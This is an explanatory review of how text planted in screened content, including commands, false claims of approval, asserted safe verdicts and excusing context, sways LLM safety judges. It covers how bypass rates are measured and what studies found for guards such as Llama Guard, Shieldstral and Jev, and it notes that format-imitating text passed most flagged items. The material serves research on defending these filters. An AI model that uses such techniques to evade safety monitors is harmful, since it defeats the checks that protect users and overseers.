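# Instructions and False Claims of Approval Written to Sway AI Safety Judges

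## What is a safety judge, and how can the text it reads address it?

A safety judge is a language model that labels a request, a response or a document as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots, email filters and AI agents use such models because there is too much traffic for people to read. The software around the judge lets through text labeled safe, and blocks text labeled unsafe or holds it for a human reviewer.

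The judge chooses its label by reading the text under review, so whoever wrote that text can try to address it. For example, a fraudster can add a line to a scam email falsely stating that the message has passed compliance review. The line doesn't change what the email does to its victim, but it may change the label. Words that a writer puts inside the screened content to influence the safety judge are called judge-directed text.

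### Where the judge sits and what it reads

Developers place judges at several points in an application. A judge in front of the main model checks what the user sent, and the main model never receives a request that the judge flags. A judge behind the main model checks the answer before the user sees it. In an agent, a system in which a language model operates tools such as a browser or a mailbox, a judge can check a web page before the model reads it, or a proposed action before the software carries it out. Errors are especially serious in agents because an action may run with no further review once the judge has cleared it, as Kanwat (2026) notes in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*. Karo and ToxSec (2026), in *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security*, accept one such judge as a "judgment layer" but warn developers not to treat it as an authorization mechanism. The judge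 estimates whether an action looks risky but has no list of who may do what.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter built at Meta whose input is a good example of what a judge reads. The input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories, with plain descriptions of what falls inside and outside each; an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the agent's; the conversation; and the format for the answer. The filter then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if the verdict is "unsafe", it lists the violated categories on a second line. In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The filter passes the question and flags the answer as criminal planning. A small change of wording in the instruction determines which speaker it assesses.

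Inan and colleagues wanted developers to be able to use their own policies, so they trained the model to apply whatever categories were listed in its input. For some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the list and changed the correct label to "safe". A model trained this way labels the same message differently under different rules. Because the rules are given as text, some of the words in the input are meant to affect the verdict, and the model has to distinguish them from the rest.

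Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write a language-model judge as a function:

$$R = P_\theta(X, C)$$

Here X is the material to evaluate, C is the context (instructions, criteria, examples), θ stands for the model's parameters and R is the result. For a safety judge, X is usually a single item and R is a label or a score. The formula treats X and C as separate arguments, but Kanwat observes that most guards receive the content pasted into a plain-text prompt, where it shares one stream of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) with the model's instructions. Developers put labels around the content to show where it starts and stops, but the model has only learned to follow them and may do so imperfectly. Some designs separate content from instructions more firmly. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard keeps the policy in the system message,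 a part of the prompt that text in the content cannot change. OpenAI also trained the model to rank instructions by where they come from, though this ranking is learned too.

### Prompt injection and the early warnings

The underlying weakness is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection*, a series of posts that the software developer Simon Willison began in September 2022, defines it as a class of security vulnerabilities in software built on large language models. An attacker supplies input that the software should treat as data, and the model follows it as an instruction. Willison later explained the problem with a translation app. The developer tells the model to translate whatever the user types and to ignore any request to do something else. The user then types that they have changed their mind and would like a poem in the voice of a pirate. The user can answer a stricter instruction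 from the developer with a cleverer reply, and Willison thought this back-and-forth was a waste of time.

Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, hoped that model providers would one day offer a clean separation between instructions and user input, and asked for formal research proving that this could give solid protection. The next day, Willison discussed one of the most common proposed fixes, having an AI model classify the incoming text first. That classifier is a safety judge, and it also has to read the attacker's text. Eponymous Pickle's *AI Directed Security Issues* (2022) quotes Willison as "very confident that adding more AI is not the right way to go".

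Fifteen months later, Inan and colleagues released Llama Guard. Near the end of their paper, they also warned that Llama Guard is itself a language model, so prompt injection might change its behaviour or bypass the filter altogether. They reported no measurement of how susceptible it was. Research on language-model judges in general was slow to address such attacks. In April 2026, Al Masoud and colleagues compared a dozen earlier surveys and found that most either left out attacks on judges or mentioned them briefly.

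Willison's objection seems right about guarantees. But a filter that sometimes fails may still be worth having, depending on how often it fails and against what.

Attacking a judge also differs from attacking a translation app because the attacker only has to change one word of the output or push one probability below a threshold, not make the model write something else, such as a poem. This may not require an instruction, since a false statement is enough if the judge gives it weight.

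### Three designs

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model with written grading instructions. The developer can change the policy by editing those instructions. Inan and colleagues used GPT-4 as a prompted judge to compare with Llama Guard, and *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used five recent models from the GPT and GLM families as prompted judges. These judges are slow, typically taking between 4 and 24 seconds per decision in the tests by Li and colleagues.

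A guard model is a safety judge trained for filtering. Meta made Llama Guard by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a general model, on three quarters of the 13,997 requests and responses that its in-house testers had labelled. ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard are other examples. Many guard models are small enough for a developer to run on local hardware, and they choose their answers from a short fixed list. Gpt-oss-safeguard and some other recent guards take a policy that the developer writes, so the distinction between guard models and prompted judges has become less clear.

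A decision model returns probabilities over answers fixed in advance and writes no free text. *DecisionRobust* (2026) describes such models as mapping instructions and observations directly to choices, binary judgments and scores. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, is the most relevant example here. Almeida (2026) announced it in September 2026 in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* and listed checking prompts, reasoning traces and outputs among its uses. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares it with several other decision models, including one from Microsoft.

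According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, a developer sends Jev a "state", which holds the material to assess, along with typed questions. Depending on the question's type, Jev picks an option from a list, places the state on a scale, or gives the probability that a statement is true. Li and colleagues describe TypeSafe AI's recommended filter, in which Jev answers five questions about every message. Four are yes/no questions about whether the message is a jailbreak (an attempt to get the assistant to drop its rules), a harmful request, a request for medical advice, or a sign of self-harm. The fifth is about how severe the harm would be. Ordinary code then applies thresholds. In the strict version, a probability of 0.35 on any of the four yes/no questions sends the message to review, and 0.70 blocks it or, for self-harm, sends it to a support path. Jev's median decision time was 0.7 seconds.

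Jev cannot return an answer outside the list, and in that narrow sense Almeida is right that it cannot hallucinate, but Karo and ToxSec point out that it can still be confidently wrong. The developer's questions and the content travel in different fields, which at first sight is the separation that Willison asked for. However, the model has to take both into account to answer, so the content can still influence the answer. According to Li and colleagues, TypeSafe AI lists adversarial content in the state among Jev's known failure modes, but gives no figures.

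### What the writer controls

Li and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions about the attacker as Kanwat. The attacker controls only the screened content, which may be a user message, an email, a web page, a document or the output of a tool. The developer sets the policy, the questions and the thresholds, and the attacker cannot access the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

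Li and colleagues distinguish writers who see only what the filter did with a message, writers who have read the judge's questions, and writers who buy access to the judge and practise on it. They treat the second case as the realistic default because TypeSafe AI publishes its recommended questions. Adding a plain sentence by hand requires none of this knowledge or access.

A judge J labels a harmful text h as unsafe, and the writer then adds some text t without changing h. The attempt succeeds if J labels h and t together as safe. Kanwat requires h to remain present and readable, and excludes attacks that remove, paraphrase or obscure it. Without that condition the results would be hard to interpret, because a fraudster who keeps softening a scam email may end up with one that the judge should label safe. If h is unchanged, the email is still an attempt to get the same money from the same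 victim, so t is the likely cause of a changed verdict.

This leaves out disguised content and machine-optimised strings. Disguised content hides the harm itself, for instance behind another language or an encoding, so the judge fails to recognise it. Machine-optimised strings come from an automated search against a model. They often look like gibberish and need not contain any claim for a judge to accept or reject, whereas plain judge-directed text is readable and anyone can write it. Kanwat's main subject, content that confuses a guard about which text it should grade, is also different because it does not depend on persuading the guard of anything.

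How directly a user can address the judge depends on where the judge sits. A judge placed before the main model reads the user's own words, while one placed after it reads the answer. Llama Guard sees the request alongside the answer, but a developer can also build an output judge that sees only the answer. To reach that judge, the user has to get the main model to repeat the judge-directed text in its response while also complying with the harmful request, so both models have to fail. *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) showed that machine-optimised text can pass from the request into the response and mislead the judge. Success with plain text in a request is therefore weak evidence about judges that see only responses.

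### Four kinds of judge-directed text

For example, a scam email tells the recipient that a parcel is waiting and asks for a small fee through a link. A company's mail filter uses a safety judge, which labels the email as phishing. The fraudster keeps the original text and adds one line, which can be of four kinds.

| Kind | What the writer adds | In the scam email |
|---|---|---|
| Command | An order telling the judge what to do or what label to return | A line telling the filter to mark the email as legitimate |
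| Authority claim | A statement that some person or system has permitted or approved the content | A line stating that the head of compliance authorised the mailing |
| Asserted verdict | A statement that a check has already found the content safe | A line stating that the email has passed compliance review |
| Excusing context | A purpose or setting that makes the content seem acceptable | A line stating that the email is part of a staff training exercise |

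A command addressed to the judge works only if the judge obeys it. Other text addressed to the judge makes statements, such as a line about a compliance review. When these work, it is because the judge gives weight to claims it cannot check. An obvious precaution is to tell the judge to ignore any instructions inside the content. This suits commands but not statements, which don't instruct the judge to do anything.

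People often mix authority claims and asserted verdicts in ordinary speech, so the difference is easy to miss. An authority claim is about permission. It leaves open whether the email is harmful, because a manager can authorise a harmful email. An asserted verdict answers the question that the developer asked the judge. Li and colleagues tried both on phishing emails, and Jev changed its label more often after an asserted verdict than after an authority claim alone. A fraudster can easily put both into one line, and a test that uses such a line cannot show which one affected the label.

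Excusing context is the hardest kind to score because it is sometimes true. Companies do send their own staff fake phishing emails as training, and a judge that sees only the email cannot tell a real exercise from an invented one. A chatbot user may also mention a teaching purpose and, in the same sentence, narrow the request, for example to a general explanation of why people do something, with no instructions for doing it. Li and colleagues tested a sentence of this sort and conceded that a judge that passes the message is not necessarily mistaken, since an answer to the narrower question may do little harm. Unlike the stated purpose, which is an excuse, the narrowing changes the request itself, so a judge may be right to respond to it.

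## How is success measured, and when does a reported rate mean something?

Tests of judge-directed text usually report a bypass rate. Researchers show a judge harmful items with nothing added, note which ones it flags, and then show it the same items with the extra text. If J is the judge, h a harmful text and t the added text, the rate is:

$$\text{bypass rate}(t) = \frac{\text{number of } h \text{ with } J(h) = \text{unsafe and } J(h + t) = \text{safe}}{\text{number of } h \text{ with } J(h) = \text{unsafe}}$$

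The denominator leaves out harmful items that the judge passes without the added text, because the text can't cause a miss that happens anyway. Dividing by all harmful items would also make weak judges look more resistant than they are. If a judge flags only 10 of 100 scam emails, its rate could never exceed 10%, even if one added sentence reversed every correct verdict.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a bypass. In one test by Li and colleagues, an added sentence made Jev more lenient on 19 of the 79 harmful requests it had flagged. Twelve dropped from "block" to "review", where a person would still see them, and 7 passed. Li and colleagues count only the 7, which gives a bypass rate of 9%. Counting all 19 would have given 24%.

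### From a bypass rate to missed emails

A bypass rate describes the detections that a judge loses, so it means little without the clean detection rate. When Li and colleagues gave Jev 100 phishing emails with nothing added, it flagged 62 and missed 38. They then added text imitating the result of an earlier moderation check, and 24% of the flagged emails passed. That is about 15 emails, so total misses rose from 38 to about 53. With d for the clean detection rate and b for the bypass rate:

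$$\text{miss rate with added text} = (1 - d) + d \cdot b = 0.38 + 0.62 \times 0.24 \approx 0.53$$

The sum assumes that the added text doesn't help the judge catch any of the 38 emails it had missed, but added text can have that effect. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) put fixed sentences around chatbot replies, and one of these sentences led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful replies it had previously passed.

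Comparing judges by bypass rate alone can be misleading, because the rate covers only the harmful items each judge flagged before the attack. Kanwat found an attack that bypassed ShieldGemma on 100% of flagged items, while the best attack against Qwen3Guard succeeded on 93.4%. But ShieldGemma had flagged only 28% of the harmful items before the attack, and Qwen3Guard had flagged 89%. Per hundred harmful items, the attacks therefore eliminated 28 of ShieldGemma's detections and about 83 of Qwen3Guard's.

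The false-alarm rate matters too, since a judge that flags everything has a bypass rate of zero but is useless. In the moderation test by Li and colleagues, Jev flagged 27% of harmless requests, while the prompted judges flagged 9% to 17%.

### Repeat disagreement

Judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same input. If a judge flags an email and later passes it with a sentence added, the added sentence may not have caused the change.

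Li and colleagues measured how often judges change their decisions on identical input by sending 200 moderation requests and 200 emails to each judge twice more. Jev's decision changed in 1.0% of the moderation comparisons and none of the email ones. For the prompted judges, they give a range of 4.0% to 8.6%, though their detailed figures run from 4.8% to 8.6% on moderation and from 1.5% to 5.2% on email. A 5% bypass rate is therefore no evidence of an effect on a judge that changes 8% of its decisions on identical input, but it would be well above the rate at which Jev changes its own.

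Developers often try to remove this noise by setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that this cut repeat disagreement from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, also fixed the model version and ran four judges ten times on the same comparisons of chatbot answers. Repeat disagreement ranged from 0.13% to about 10%, depending on the judge and the benchmark, and was concentrated in close calls. On items where the main judge's verdict changed at least once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects that rounding differences and the way cloud servers batch requests are responsible, but didn't test these causes, and recommends at least five runs. These judges graded quality, so the exact rates may not apply to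 safety.

Published figures for how often a judge disagrees with itself on the same item are hard to compare because researchers define disagreement differently. Zhou and colleagues count an item if three verdicts on it are not all the same. Suppose a judge flags an item with probability q each time. Two verdicts then differ with probability 2q(1 − q), while three fail to agree with probability 3q(1 − q), so using three verdicts gives a figure 1.5 times as high as using two for the same judge. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.17% for Jev, but that is the share of repeated calls that returned a wrong answer on questions Jev had already answered correctly.

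Repeat disagreement is also only a rough baseline for a bypass rate, because it counts verdict changes in both directions, while a bypass is always a change from unsafe to safe. A closer control would be to resubmit the flagged items with nothing added and count how many pass.

Neutral text is another useful control because some judges react to any extra words. Kanwat found that adding harmless text with no command or claim after the request got 41% of flagged items past Llama Guard 3 and about 4% past Shieldstral, another guard model. If a claim of approval got 40% of flagged items past Llama Guard 3, the claim itself might therefore have had no effect.

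### What a zero means

Many tests in this field use 100 items or fewer, and the judge flags even fewer. A confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one. The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If no item passes, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the judge can't be swayed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the textbook interval for small tests and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

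The Wilson interval contains every true rate p that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p itself. If the judge passes 0 of n flagged items, the condition is:

$$p \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \le \frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2} \approx \frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}$$

| Flagged items | Items passed | Upper end of the 95% Wilson interval |
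|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 11.4% |
| 62 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 75 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.3% |

Zero successful bypasses in 75 attempts is compatible with a true bypass rate of about 5%, and zero in 30 with about 11%. At those rates, a spammer who sends a million emails would get about 50,000 or 110,000 of them past the judge.

Li and colleagues used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. When all the results are zero, every sample is too, so they report an interval of [0, 0] for several attacks on Jev. With no successes in 79 flagged requests, the Wilson upper bound is 4.6%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared interval methods in simulations and strongly advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items.

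The choice of method matters less when the rate is further from zero. For the 24% in the phishing example, Li and colleagues give an interval of 15% to 35%, or 9 to 22 extra misses, and the Wilson interval is nearly the same. Both intervals account only for chance in which emails were sampled, not for a different wording or another kind of email.

### The best of many variants

Researchers usually try several wordings, and readers tend to remember the highest rate. Suppose that 20 wordings all have a true bypass rate of 5%, and that researchers test each one on 62 flagged emails. If the results were independent, there would be about an 85% chance that at least one wording got 6 or more emails through. Six out of 62 is almost 10%, about twice the true rate.

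For each guard model, Kanwat reports the result for the strongest of 52 attack families, notes that the interval is "unadjusted for the maximum", and also gives the result for an attack chosen before the test. On Shieldstral the two figures are 99.2% and 71.7%. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference between the attacks, but only the second figure is free of the bias from picking the highest result. Another way to avoid that bias is to choose the best variant on one set of items and measure it on another.

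Giving the attacker several tries at each item is a different matter. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability:

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of attacks on chatbots in which one method had 392 tries per request and the other had a single scored answer. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. Hu and colleagues measured the difference on Jev: a single proposed edit changed 13.1% of correct decisions, and a full automated search changed 43.2% on the same cases. Both figures can be useful, because some attackers can retry, but the rate for a sentence that someone writes once should be compared with single-try figures.

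### Pooled tasks and changed requests

A success rate averaged over several tasks may be far from the rate for any one of them. The imitation check result got 24% of Jev's flagged phishing emails through, but none of its 79 flagged moderation requests. Pooling the two would give about 11%, and a developer who filters email would underestimate the problem by about half. Pooling attack methods can also hide large differences. Hu and colleagues report that their attacks changed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions overall, but rates for single methods ranged from 2.4% to 92.0%. The overall figure depends on how many cases of each method the test included.

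A more serious problem arises when the added words change the right answer, as with the sentence that narrows a request to a general explanation. Li and colleagues added that sentence to requests that GPT-6 Astra had flagged, and 56% then got through. They didn't check what an assistant would have written in reply, so the 56% can't be read as an error rate.

Hu and colleagues tried to remove such cases by having language models review 7,802 edited inputs and keeping the 5,586 whose correct answer had not changed. This mattered most for a method that adds wrong options closely resembling the right one. The review lowered that method's success rate from 38.4% to 8.3%, because many of the new "wrong" options were correct.

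The original test items can also be mislabeled, so a judge may be marked wrong for passing a harmless request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activity from a published test set. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

### Paired tests and human checks

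Showing a judge the same items with and without the added text is a stronger test than using two separate samples, because the mix of hard and easy items is the same in both conditions. The usual method is McNemar's test, which ignores items whose verdict stayed the same and compares the number that changed from unsafe to safe with the number that changed from safe to unsafe. If the text had no effect, the two verdicts on an item would be like two draws from the same distribution, so a change in either direction would be equally likely. Random changes therefore tend to cancel out, which they can't do in a bypass rate because it counts only changes from unsafe to safe.

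Zhou and colleagues tested nine sentences on each judge. With one of them, GPT-4o-mini's verdict changed from unsafe to safe on 14 harmful replies and from safe to unsafe on 5. A fair coin tossed 19 times gives a split at least this uneven 6.4% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. The Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are several tests, raises the 6.4% to 44.5%. On the same judge, their strongest sentence moved 58 replies one way and 2 the other, which chance can't plausibly explain. Scoring each altered reply three times and taking the majority lowered that sentence's rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. For DeepSeek's model, repeated scoring of the same reply gave different verdicts 4.8% of the time. This is higher than any of the model's rates under added text, so Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion from those rates.

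Arawjo recommends a slightly less conservative version of McNemar's test for small samples. Li and colleagues instead check whether two confidence intervals overlap, and treat the judges or attacks as indistinguishable if they do. That is too strict when both are tested on the same items, because a paired test can find a clear difference even when the intervals overlap. To compare two judges with a paired test, researchers should use the items that both flag unaided, as Kanwat does when comparing versions of a guard.

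Statistics can't show whether a changed verdict was wrong, so people have to read some of the items. Zhou and colleagues had 145 items checked, 100 of which had changed verdicts. They confirmed 90 of those changes as judge errors, including all 44 from unsafe to safe. The other 10 were replies that the benchmark had labelled as refusals although they contained usable harmful content. Across the whole set, the human and benchmark labels disagreed on about 8% of items, which is as large as many reported bypass rates. The check was limited because one of the two readers was an author, the other saw only 40 items, and about half of the changed verdicts came from a simple keyword filter.

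When a language model does the checking, as in the review by Hu and colleagues, its mistakes affect the final rate. Arawjo recommends having people label a random subset and using their labels to estimate and correct the model's bias. High agreement between the model and people doesn't remove the need for this correction. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of a false finding was often greatest when agreement scores were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers commonly call almost perfect.

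## How often do direct commands to the judge work?

Commands, such as the line telling a mail filter to mark a scam email as legitimate, rarely work on recent safety judges. They have worked much more often on models that grade essays, papers or chatbot answers, but many of those tests used older models and counted smaller changes as successes.

### Tests on guard models

Kanwat ran the most careful test, on Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model that Mistral AI released in August 2026. Kanwat took 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of blunt harmful requests, and kept the 75 that Shieldstral rated as more than 90% likely to be unsafe. Kanwat then added a sentence telling Shieldstral to disregard the preceding text. None of the 75 requests passed, even when Kanwat presented the sentence as a note or as an instruction from the developer.

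The true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The test was also hard for the attacker, because Shieldstral classified all 75 requests with very high confidence. When a guard rates a request as only 55% likely to be unsafe, a much smaller change in the rating would reverse the verdict.

Kanwat's larger test included such borderline items. It covered five guards and drew on six public datasets, and an item counted as flagged at a probability of 50%. Kanwat tried several texts that contained only an instruction and reported the most successful one for each guard. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

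| Guard model | Clean detection rate | Bypass rate of the best command | Detections lost per 100 harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 50.0% | 7.0% | 3.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 62.3% | 2.9% | 1.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 28.0% | 20.2% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 89.3% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 56.5% | 6.2% | 3.5 |

These rates are probably a little too high, since picking the best of several texts favours the attacker, but four of the five are still at or below 7.0%. On those four guards, adding a command to a harmful text that the guard already catches will usually fail to get it through. The guards' ordinary misses are a bigger problem. Shieldstral missed half of the harmful items with no command added, and the best command would have made it miss only 3 or 4 more per hundred.

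ShieldGemma is the exception. Before the test, Kanwat had predicted in writing that commands would get at most 10% of flagged items past any guard, and ShieldGemma's result, with an interval of 14% to 27%, refuted this. But ShieldGemma may have been reacting to the presence of extra text rather than obeying the command. In Kanwat's other tests, one kind of added text got about 84% of flagged items past it, and whether that text was harmful or harmless made almost no difference.

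A command to disregard the text above also doesn't specify what the judge should answer. Kanwat tried a more direct demand on gpt-oss-safeguard, telling it to return the label for harmless content. This got 6 of 30 flagged AdvBench requests through (20%, with an interval of 10% to 37%). A plain assertion that the content was safe got none of 30 past the same guard and none of 29 past Llama Guard 4, a larger model from Meta. If the demand and the assertion were tested on the same 30 requests, as seems likely, a paired test gives a 3% probability of a result this uneven by chance. This is some evidence that the guard responds more to a demand for a label than to a bare assertion, but it rests on six requests.

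Part of the 20% could come from gpt-oss-safeguard giving different verdicts on the same request. It returns a verdict without a probability, so Kanwat counted a request as flagged if at least two of three calls flagged it. A request that the guard flags two-thirds of the time would pass a third of the time with nothing added. However, the guard flagged AdvBench requests more often than those from any other source Kanwat used, so the 30 probably included few such borderline cases.

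Text that imitated the judge's input format worked far better than any command. In the larger test, it got more than 90% of flagged items past each of the five guards.

### False approvals on the same guard

Kanwat also tested statements that falsely reported a favourable decision, adding them to 200 harmful items that Shieldstral otherwise flags. The four statements were an assessment calling the content safe, a record from a moderation system, an approval note from a safety team, and the supposed output of an earlier guard. Between 6% and 19% of the items passed, depending on the statement.

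Kanwat describes false claims of approval as working poorly, which is fair in comparison with the imitation attack. But they got 38 of 200 items past the guard (19%, Wilson interval 14% to 25%). A fraudster whose emails were all being caught would benefit considerably from a line that got about one in five through. The best command reached only 7.0% on the same guard, so Kanwat's summary that "the guard is not persuaded" fits the command better than the approvals.

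Kanwat added this test after the main study and labels it exploratory. The test also mixes asserted verdicts with an authority claim (the note from the safety team), and Kanwat gives only the range for the four, so readers can't tell which kind worked better.

### What OpenAI's hijacking score measures

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives a figure that looks much worse for gpt-oss-safeguard. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 0.512 on a test called prompt injection hijacking, meaning it resisted about 51% of the attempts and failed against about 49%.

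*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) describes how OpenAI trains models to rank instructions by their source. It used a test in which a system message tells the model not to say "access granted" unless the user meets a secret condition, and a user message tries to make the model say it anyway. The test does not involve labelling content. Its examples came from Tensor Trust, a dataset in which attackers write messages to extract the phrase and defenders write system prompts to prevent it. The attackers were trying to beat a specific defence, so their messages may be more skilful than a single plain sentence.

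| Model | Hijacking score |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.917 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.780 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.639 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.512 |

The scores for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and for the two general models OpenAI made the guards from also appear in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Both guards did worse than the general models they came from. OpenAI noticed this but didn't explain it, and called for more research.

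OpenAI stresses that its safety scores describe the models as chatbots, a use it does not recommend, so the 0.512 does not estimate how often a command changes a safety label. Kanwat's figures for the same model, 6.2% for the best command in the larger test and 20% for the demand for a label, are closer to that estimate. The score is still relevant to developers who rely on keeping the policy in the system message, because it shows that a user's message can often override a system message on this model, at least when the two give conflicting orders about what to say.

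### Judges that give quality scores

Researchers have tested commands more often on models that grade quality than on safety judges. The attacker in these tests is usually a student, author or company that wants a higher mark and commands the judge to give one.

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tried a one-sentence command of this kind on five models, each of which did four grading tasks with 50 items per task. They counted an attempt as successful if the score moved by at least 2 points or, where the judge compared two answers, if its choice changed.

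| Judge | First released | Success rate of the command | Reported rate of changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | March 2025 | 66.7% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | September 2024 | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | March 2025 | 57.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 32.4% | 18.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 29.8% | 16.9% |

Al Masoud and colleagues conclude from this study that judges "remain fundamentally susceptible" to such overrides and that open models are more vulnerable than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The gap between the two groups is large enough to be convincing. But the two stronger models are now several generations old, and the three open ones are small by current standards, so the rates are weak evidence about the prompted judges that a developer would choose in late 2026.

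The success rates also aren't bypass rates. A score that rises from 5 to 7 counts as a success even if it changes no decision, and by the stated definition so does a score that falls by 2. The last column is closer to a bypass rate, but Maloyan and Namiot don't make clear whether its figures are shares of all attempts or only of the successful ones. If they are shares of the successful ones, the command changed GPT-4's verdict in about 6% of attempts (0.324 × 0.185), which is close to what Kanwat found for most guards.

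The success rate also depends on what the attacker controls. Maloyan and Namiot tested attackers who could write only the graded text and attackers who could also tamper with the judge's instructions. Averaged over models and tasks, the command succeeded 42.3% of the time for the first group and 58.7% for the second. The five success rates in the table average 49.3%, about halfway between, so they probably combine both kinds of attack. They are likely to be somewhat too high for someone who can only add a line to an essay.

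Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), repeats the same rates with wider confidence intervals. The original paper gives margins of 3 to 5 percentage points, while the thesis gives 6 to 7, which is as precise as 200 items per model allow. With the wider margins, the results for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are indistinguishable.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) report even higher rates in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. They tested 15 attacks, including plain commands and a template that combines a command with several other tricks. The combined template succeeded 94.55% of the time on judges that scored machine translations one at a time, and 51.06% of the time on judges that chose between a poor translation and a good one.

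Both numbers are easy to misread because of how Li, Xu and colleagues count successes. For single scores, they subtract the change in the text's measured quality from the change in the judge's score, and count any positive result as a success. An attack therefore succeeds if the added command makes the translation measurably worse and the judge's score stays the same. For choices between two translations, they count every case where the judge fails to choose the better one, so a judge that picked at random would be at 50% with no attack. The study is good evidence that the combined template was the strongest of the 15 attacks, as it was for all four judges in the main comparison, but it doesn't show that commands reverse 95% of decisions.

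Other studies have put commands into documents that a model might grade in practice. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) inserted a command in school essays telling the model to award the top mark. Marks rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The grading prompt had no protections, and the study suggests that adding a rule against following instructions in the essay could help.

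Results vary widely in tests on scientific papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) added commands to papers that models had given low scores. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then raised its score for 96.43% of the papers from the NeurIPS 2022 conference but only 25.84% of those from ICLR 2025, so a single success rate for the model would mean little. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found clear effects on most of the models it tested, but little or no reaction from the 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1.

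Newer models share this weakness. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* also tested Gemini 3 Flash and found that one explicit instruction shifted its scores substantially. *Beyond Imitation* (October 2026) compared several AI systems for reviewing papers and reported that injected text strongly influenced all of them, including the paper's own system.

### Why a command may fail

The difference between safety judges and quality graders could have several causes. None of these studies tested the same command on the same model in both roles, which would help tell these causes apart.

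One likely cause is training. When a text in a guard model's training data contains an order, the correct output is still a label for the whole text, so the model gets no reward for obeying. General-purpose models are trained in nearly the opposite way, since their developers reward them for doing what users ask. Gpt-oss-safeguard started as a general-purpose model, and it was the guard that let 20% through when the text demanded a label. That fits the explanation, but ShieldGemma's 20.2% does not, unless that guard was reacting to extra text of any kind.

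Prompted judges are harder to explain this way because they have no special training as filters. Yet Li and colleagues found that commands got at most 6% of flagged requests past any of their GPT and GLM judges in the moderation test. Part of the reason may be that models are trained to rank instructions by source, which should make them follow a developer's policy over an order in a user's message. The GPT-4 of 2023 came before OpenAI published that method, which might help explain why it was easier to override. But Gemini 3 Flash is recent and still changed its scores for papers, so newer training can't be the whole explanation either.

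The effect of a direct command probably also depends on the question the judge has to answer. A teacher's grading model assesses an essay's argument and language, and an order to award full marks has no obvious bearing on either. A safety judge checks for misuse, and an order to the judge is a sign of misuse. Jev's recommended filter includes a jailbreak question, and an order to ignore instructions is a good reason to answer yes to it. According to TypeSafe AI's guide, Jev treats such orders that way.

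Some measurements suggest that commands and false claims of approval can backfire. When Li and colleagues added false signs of approval to harmful requests, two of the five versions raised Jev's estimated probability of a jailbreak, by 0.15 and 0.10. Kanwat's imitation attack got all 75 requests past Shieldstral by itself, but a version that included the command got only 69 through. That drop would be unexpected if Shieldstral were inclined to obey the command.

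The best command got only 2.9% of flagged items past Llama Guard 3, while harmless text got 41% past it. If extra text of any kind makes this guard more lenient, a command should have had some of that effect too. Perhaps the command also made the guard more likely to flag the item, which offset that effect. But the harmless text may have been longer, so a fair test would compare a command with a harmless sentence of the same length in the same place.

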